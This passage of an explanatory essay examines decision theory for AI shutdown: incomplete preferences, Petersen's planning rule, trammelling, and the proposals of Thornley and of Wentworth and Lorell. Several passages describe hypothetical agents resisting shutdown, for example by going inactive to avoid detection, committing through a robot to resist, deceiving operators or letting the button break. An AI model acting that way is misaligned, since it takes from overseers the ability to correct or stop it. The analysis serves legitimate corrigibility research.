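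A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end, predicting its later choices and taking them into account. Ordinary backward induction cannot proceed when the agent might later choose either of two options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's method of splitting the problem into one version for each option the agent might choose, solving each version, and comparing the solutions.

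With strong maximality alone, this method doesn't guarantee opportunism. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A and C. Strong maximality permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B. When all three are available, it rules out B because B is worse than A, and then C because C is tied with B. Backward induction compares only two of these options at a time, so an agent that can take A now, or choose between B and C later, may end up with C. This example can't arise if the agent's preferences are transitive, because it would then prefer A to C.

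Petersen proves that backward induction based on DSM does reach a strongly maximal outcome under certainty. He also proves a consistency result under uncertainty without the earlier condition on probabilities, so the result covers variants of Newcomb's problem, in which the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterward.

A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choosers because, by construction, they never carry out a plan that was suboptimal at the start. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. This objection doesn't affect the results for naive and sophisticated choosers, because DSM never requires them to choose against their preferences.

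Petersen also lists an article, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, incomplete preferences can conflict with dynamic consistency even in mundane decisions where no preference changes. The article characterizes the most permissive choice rule for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences in this setting. Permissiveness matters because a rule could also secure consistency by ranking every option, but the preferences would then be complete.

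### Are decision trees a good model?

Wentworth doubted that examples with small decision trees reveal much about real agents. A small tree implicitly assigns zero probability to most possible trades, and he thought the counterexamples depended on this. He expected them to matter less in a world with many more opportunities to trade.

Petersen answered that his theorems make no assumption about the size or complexity of the tree. They hold whenever some decision tree faithfully represents the agent's problem and the agent applies the right rule to it. An agent with the wrong tree in mind may still choose badly, but so may an agent with complete preferences. For example, an agent in the sweetening pump that thinks the album is the last thing on offer may keep the egg, then learn that it could have had a dollar as well. An agent that was exactly indifferent between the egg and the album could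 make the same mistake.

This answers the worry about size, but not the question of how much memory and computation such planning needs. No real agent can list every plan in a very large tree. An agent with a utility function has to approximate too, but it can give each position a single number and forget how it got there. An agent using DSM has to remember its plan, or enough about what it passed up to avoid settling for something worse. The extra memory and computation don't make its strategy dominated in Petersen's sense, but training could still favour agents that don't need them.

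## Whether planning agents still end up acting as if their preferences were complete

An agent that follows DSM, Petersen's rule for choosing among whole plans, avoids dominated strategies without filling its preferential gaps. But it has to settle on a plan and turn down whatever would spoil it. In the souring pump, an agent that has taken the album reliably refuses the egg minus a dollar, although it ranks neither above the other. Someone who saw only that refusal would conclude that it prefers the album. With enough choices like this, the set of options the agent finds permissible might shrink until it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen named this worry "trammelling".

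### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen answers with Bradley's distinction between the options an agent's preferences permit, the options they require, and the option the agent actually takes. A hungry and thirsty mule stands five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water, and can't compare the two. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay to water, since its preferences permitted either.

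Petersen and Chen make the same claim about longer series of choices, provided the agent knows what may happen or at least has beliefs about it. A plan specifies what to do in every contingency, so whatever the agent does later was already part of a plan it found permissible at the start. Following that plan doesn't make the other plans less permissible. This is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem, and Petersen accepts that sceptical readers may reject it.

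### Options the agent did not foresee

The argument doesn't cover an agent that meets an option it had never considered, because none of its plans included that option. Petersen has theorems for this case, in which the agent reaches an outcome it took to be final and then discovers a further choice. Petersen extends DSM so that the agent never picks anything worse than an option it knew it could have had earlier.

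If the further choice adds no new options, no trammelling occurs (Proposition 7). The outcome the agent was heading for is still available and permissible, so its choice is as arbitrary as before.

New options can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent takes the album instead of the egg plus a dollar, and then learns that it can swap the album for the plain egg. The plain egg is worse than the egg plus a dollar, which the agent turned down, so its preferences now require it to keep the album, even though it can't rank the album against the plain egg.

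Petersen shows that there is a limit to how far planning agents end up acting as if their preferences were complete. Petersen sorts the options into comparability classes, so that the agent ranks all the options within a class against each other and none of them against options in other classes. No option is better than the best one in a class, so an agent that chooses it can never have given up something better. The agent therefore stays free to choose among the best options of the different classes. By Proposition 9, however many choices the agent faces, its choice is sure to stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes.

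The proposition assumes that preferences are transitive, that the tree contains no chance events, and that comparability is transitive too: if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. This last assumption is demanding, because someone who can't rank the egg against the album would probably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to either. That option is comparable with both, but they aren't comparable with each other, so the three can't be sorted into classes. The bound holds only for gaps that no improvement, however large, can close. Petersen's weaker result for ordinary gaps (Proposition 8) is that choice among unranked options stays arbitrary as long as none of them is worse than any other option in the tree. He left open the case where unforeseen choices and chance events occur together, though he expected his main conclusions to hold there.

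### Preferences that show in behaviour

Wentworth replied in the comments that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that missed the problem. On his reading, a DSM agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought all the trammelling happens at the start, even though nobody knows beforehand which complete preferences will result. For shutdown, he cared about what the agent does, and the fact that it might have done something else did little to reassure him. If one permissible plan ends with the shutdown button pressed and another with it unpressed, the agent might pick one and then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

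Wentworth is right that in any single run the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. When an agent with transitive preferences carries out a permissible plan under certainty, no available outcome is better than the one it reaches, so some completion of its preferences ranks that outcome first. Petersen replies that such a completion predicts the agent's other choices badly. Let A+ be an improved A and B+ an improved B, with a preferential gap between each version of A and each version of B. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may take B, and offered the same three again it may take A+. A complete ranking can allow for both choices only by tying A+ with B. But B+ then ranks above A+, so the ranking predicts that the agent will always take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, when in fact it may take A+.

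Petersen gave this example to a later commenter, who asked whether it also works within one series of choices. In Petersen's version, the agent picks A or B+, then A+ or B, and keeps both items. It may end up with A and A+, with B+ and A+, or with B+ and B, but not with A and B, because B+ and A+ together are better. A complete ranking that permits all three results would have to tie A with B+ and A+ with B, which is impossible when A+ beats A and B+ beats B. The commenter answered that each result, taken alone, still fits some complete ranking, so one might as well build an agent with that ranking.

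The gap, then, shows up across a range of situations but need not show up in any particular one. In *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth judges an agent across the whole range, by whether it would spend resources to get the button pressed, or to keep it unpressed, whenever it had the chance. A DSM agent can have a gap by this standard and still interfere with the button.

Another commenter illustrated this with the sweetening pump, in which an agent that holds A can reach A+ only by way of B. An agent following DSM makes the first trade. Petersen answered that it has no reason to favour B or A+ over the other. That is true of where the agent ends up, but the commenter's point was about the first step, where the agent reliably crosses the gap between A and B because it could then reach A+. If the button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B, the agent might go inactive to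 avoid detection, after arranging to be reactivated in better conditions. The commenter had hoped that an agent with incomplete preferences would stay on whichever side of the gap it started, which the veto rule ensures but DSM does not.

### Would a planning agent sign the contract?

Wentworth expected an agent without subagents to precommit to whatever its subagents would have agreed on. Petersen asked him for a commitment that the agent as a whole, rather than its negotiating parts, would strictly prefer to what it already does under DSM. Wentworth didn't supply one in that exchange. He later suggested working through a case in which opportunities to cross the gap in each direction arise at random and the agent can randomize its commitments.

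The pizza example with a single random offer is one such case. Mushroom is the worse outcome and pepperoni the better one on one side of the gap, and anchovy is on the other side. Suppose a single agent has the committee's preferences and plans before it knows which pizza it will start with. It has to decide how often to swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

If the agent makes both swaps less often than it could, it can raise both rates together and, as with the randomized contract, get a result it prefers even with its incomplete preferences. DSM therefore rules out every such plan, including the veto plan of never making either swap. Under each remaining plan, the agent makes at least one of the two swaps every time that swap comes up. Nothing dominates these plans, so the agent can't strictly prefer any commitment to the plan it has.

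This depends on the agent being able to randomize. If it must make each swap either always or never, no plan dominates the veto plan. Making both swaps would replace some anchovy with pepperoni, and making only one would also change the chance of anchovy, so the agent doesn't rank any of these plans against the veto plan. It might then adopt the veto plan, even though it would strictly prefer the randomized contract if someone offered it. The result also depends on timing, because an agent that first makes plans when it already holds anchovy sees nothing to gain.

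Petersen is therefore right that an agent with a full set of plans doesn't need a contract, but this is because its plan already does what the contract would have done, including crossing the gap. Each surviving plan also maximizes some weighted sum of David's and John's utilities, so an agent that has adopted one acts like a utility maximizer. The only sign of its incomplete preferences is that it could have adopted a plan with different weights. Wentworth's description of the DSM agent is accurate on this point.

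### Thornley's shutdown proposal

Whether this matters for safety depends on what purpose the gaps in an agent's preferences serve. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed agents that lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. These agents still have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, which let them pursue goals. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

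If an agent were exactly indifferent between long and short lives, any improvement to the longer life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the shorter one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much either is improved. If it also ranks all trajectories of the same length, then the trajectories of each length form a comparability class. Petersen's bound then applies, although it fails for the egg and the album.

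The gaps alone don't stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference when it chooses at random, so an agent with gaps might resist at random. He answers that a competent agent gives every length some probability, so each of its options is a lottery over the same set of lengths. He then adds the condition that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes that it has no preference between. Similarly, someone with no preference among ice cream flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel that picks one.

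Together these conditions give what Thornley calls Neutrality, meaning that the agent chooses one lottery over another if it is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one. The table shows his example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, with the total number it makes in each case.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
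| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares the two options within each column, finds that resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip either way, and allows shutdown. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always takes time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

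Developers can train simple agents towards POST. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on buttons that make the game last longer. The training lowered the reward for repeatedly choosing the same game length. The agents learned to choose the available lengths almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Neither result shows whether an agent would precommit to resisting shutdown.

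### How Thornley answers the pressure towards completeness

In a comment on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, Thornley conceded that agents which stick to their plans do get trammelled in money pumps. In the souring pump, such an agent acts as if it were indifferent between the egg and the album and preferred both to the egg minus a dollar. But he argued that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and can't reverse existing ones, so an agent that already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it would keep that preference. Wentworth had been unsure whether Petersen's approach solved the problem, but he wrote in the same thread that he was now "reasonably optimistic". He added that changing the decision rule wouldn't automatically be enough.

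The 2025 paper's fallback reply is that an agent can stick to a plan. Thornley cares less about whether doing so is rational than about whether developers can train agents to do it.

The same paper derives complete preferences for the agents it proposes to deploy. Under a few more conditions, the agent adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how likely each length is. This rule ranks every pair of lotteries that cover the same finite set of lengths, and Thornley expects deployed agents to face only such lotteries. The incomplete preferences serve their purpose in training, where the agent learns not to care about length. Complete preferences in deployment are therefore harmless for Thornley's purposes if they are the right ones.

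Wentworth and Lorell's contract is still a problem for agents of this kind. In the earlier example, an agent could cause some button presses and prevent others while the overall chance of a press stayed at 50%. Doing this improves the agent's prospects given that the button is not pressed, and leaves them the same given that it is pressed. A neutral agent will therefore interfere whenever it gives up nothing by doing so.

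Thornley discusses such cases as "managing the news", in which an agent commits in advance to resist shutdown after good news or to seek it after bad. This is a known difficulty for shutdown proposals. In one example, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf in just those cases where surviving would earn the agent $3. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given the longer life from $2.50 to about $3.33, and leaves its earnings given the shorter life at $2. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs a dollar, which the agent would lose whichever life it gets. By the same arithmetic, the agent wouldn't build the robot at any price above about 42 cents.

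Thornley responds that commitments take resources, that those taking the fewest will usually be easy for people to notice, and that the most attractive ones would mostly have the agent shut itself down. A commenter on *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* had already questioned the first point, arguing that an AI system may have idle computing time, that deceiving its operators may take fewer resources than gathering true data, and that letting a button break may take fewer than maintaining it.

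The defence also limits what "sticking to a plan" can mean. After the news arrives, a neutral agent prefers to allow shutdown if resisting means giving something up. A fully resolute agent, which carries out its plan even against its current preferences, would resist anyway and wouldn't need a robot. An agent that follows DSM keeps to its plan only when it has no preference for abandoning it, so it would allow shutdown. This weaker plan-keeping is enough to stop the money pumps for incomplete preferences, so it is the kind Thornley's proposal needs.

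Neutral agents are still vulnerable to some money pumps. They violate Independence, another axiom of expected utility, and Gustafsson has pumps for that axiom too. Thornley's earlier reply, that those pumps assume complete preferences, helps less here because deployed agents have complete preferences over the options they face. Thornley grants that the threat of such pumps might lead agents to change their preferences in ways that make them resist shutdown, but he expects such changes to be difficult, to use up resources and usually to be visible.

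### Wentworth and Lorell's own proposal

In January 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a design that uses contracts between subagents. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the AI system has one subagent with a goal for normal operation and another with a goal for shutdown, and each can veto any action. Each subagent reasons as if the shutdown button were fixed in the position that suits its own goal, whatever the system does. Both therefore agree to a contract that gives full control to the shutdown subagent if somebody presses the button and to the other subagent if nobody does. Since neither thinks it can affect the button, neither should have a reason to try, though Wentworth and Lorell say this is the claim they are least sure of.

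Someone replying in the comments expects the two subagents to combine into some sort of expected utility maximizer, if the argument of "Why Not Subagents?" generalizes. The combined agent's probability that somebody presses the button would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power, not the evidence. Thornley's deployed agents also act as if they couldn't affect when shutdown comes, but their beliefs about shutdown can be accurate. One commenter pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell's system would bet as if the button had nothing to do with whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better.
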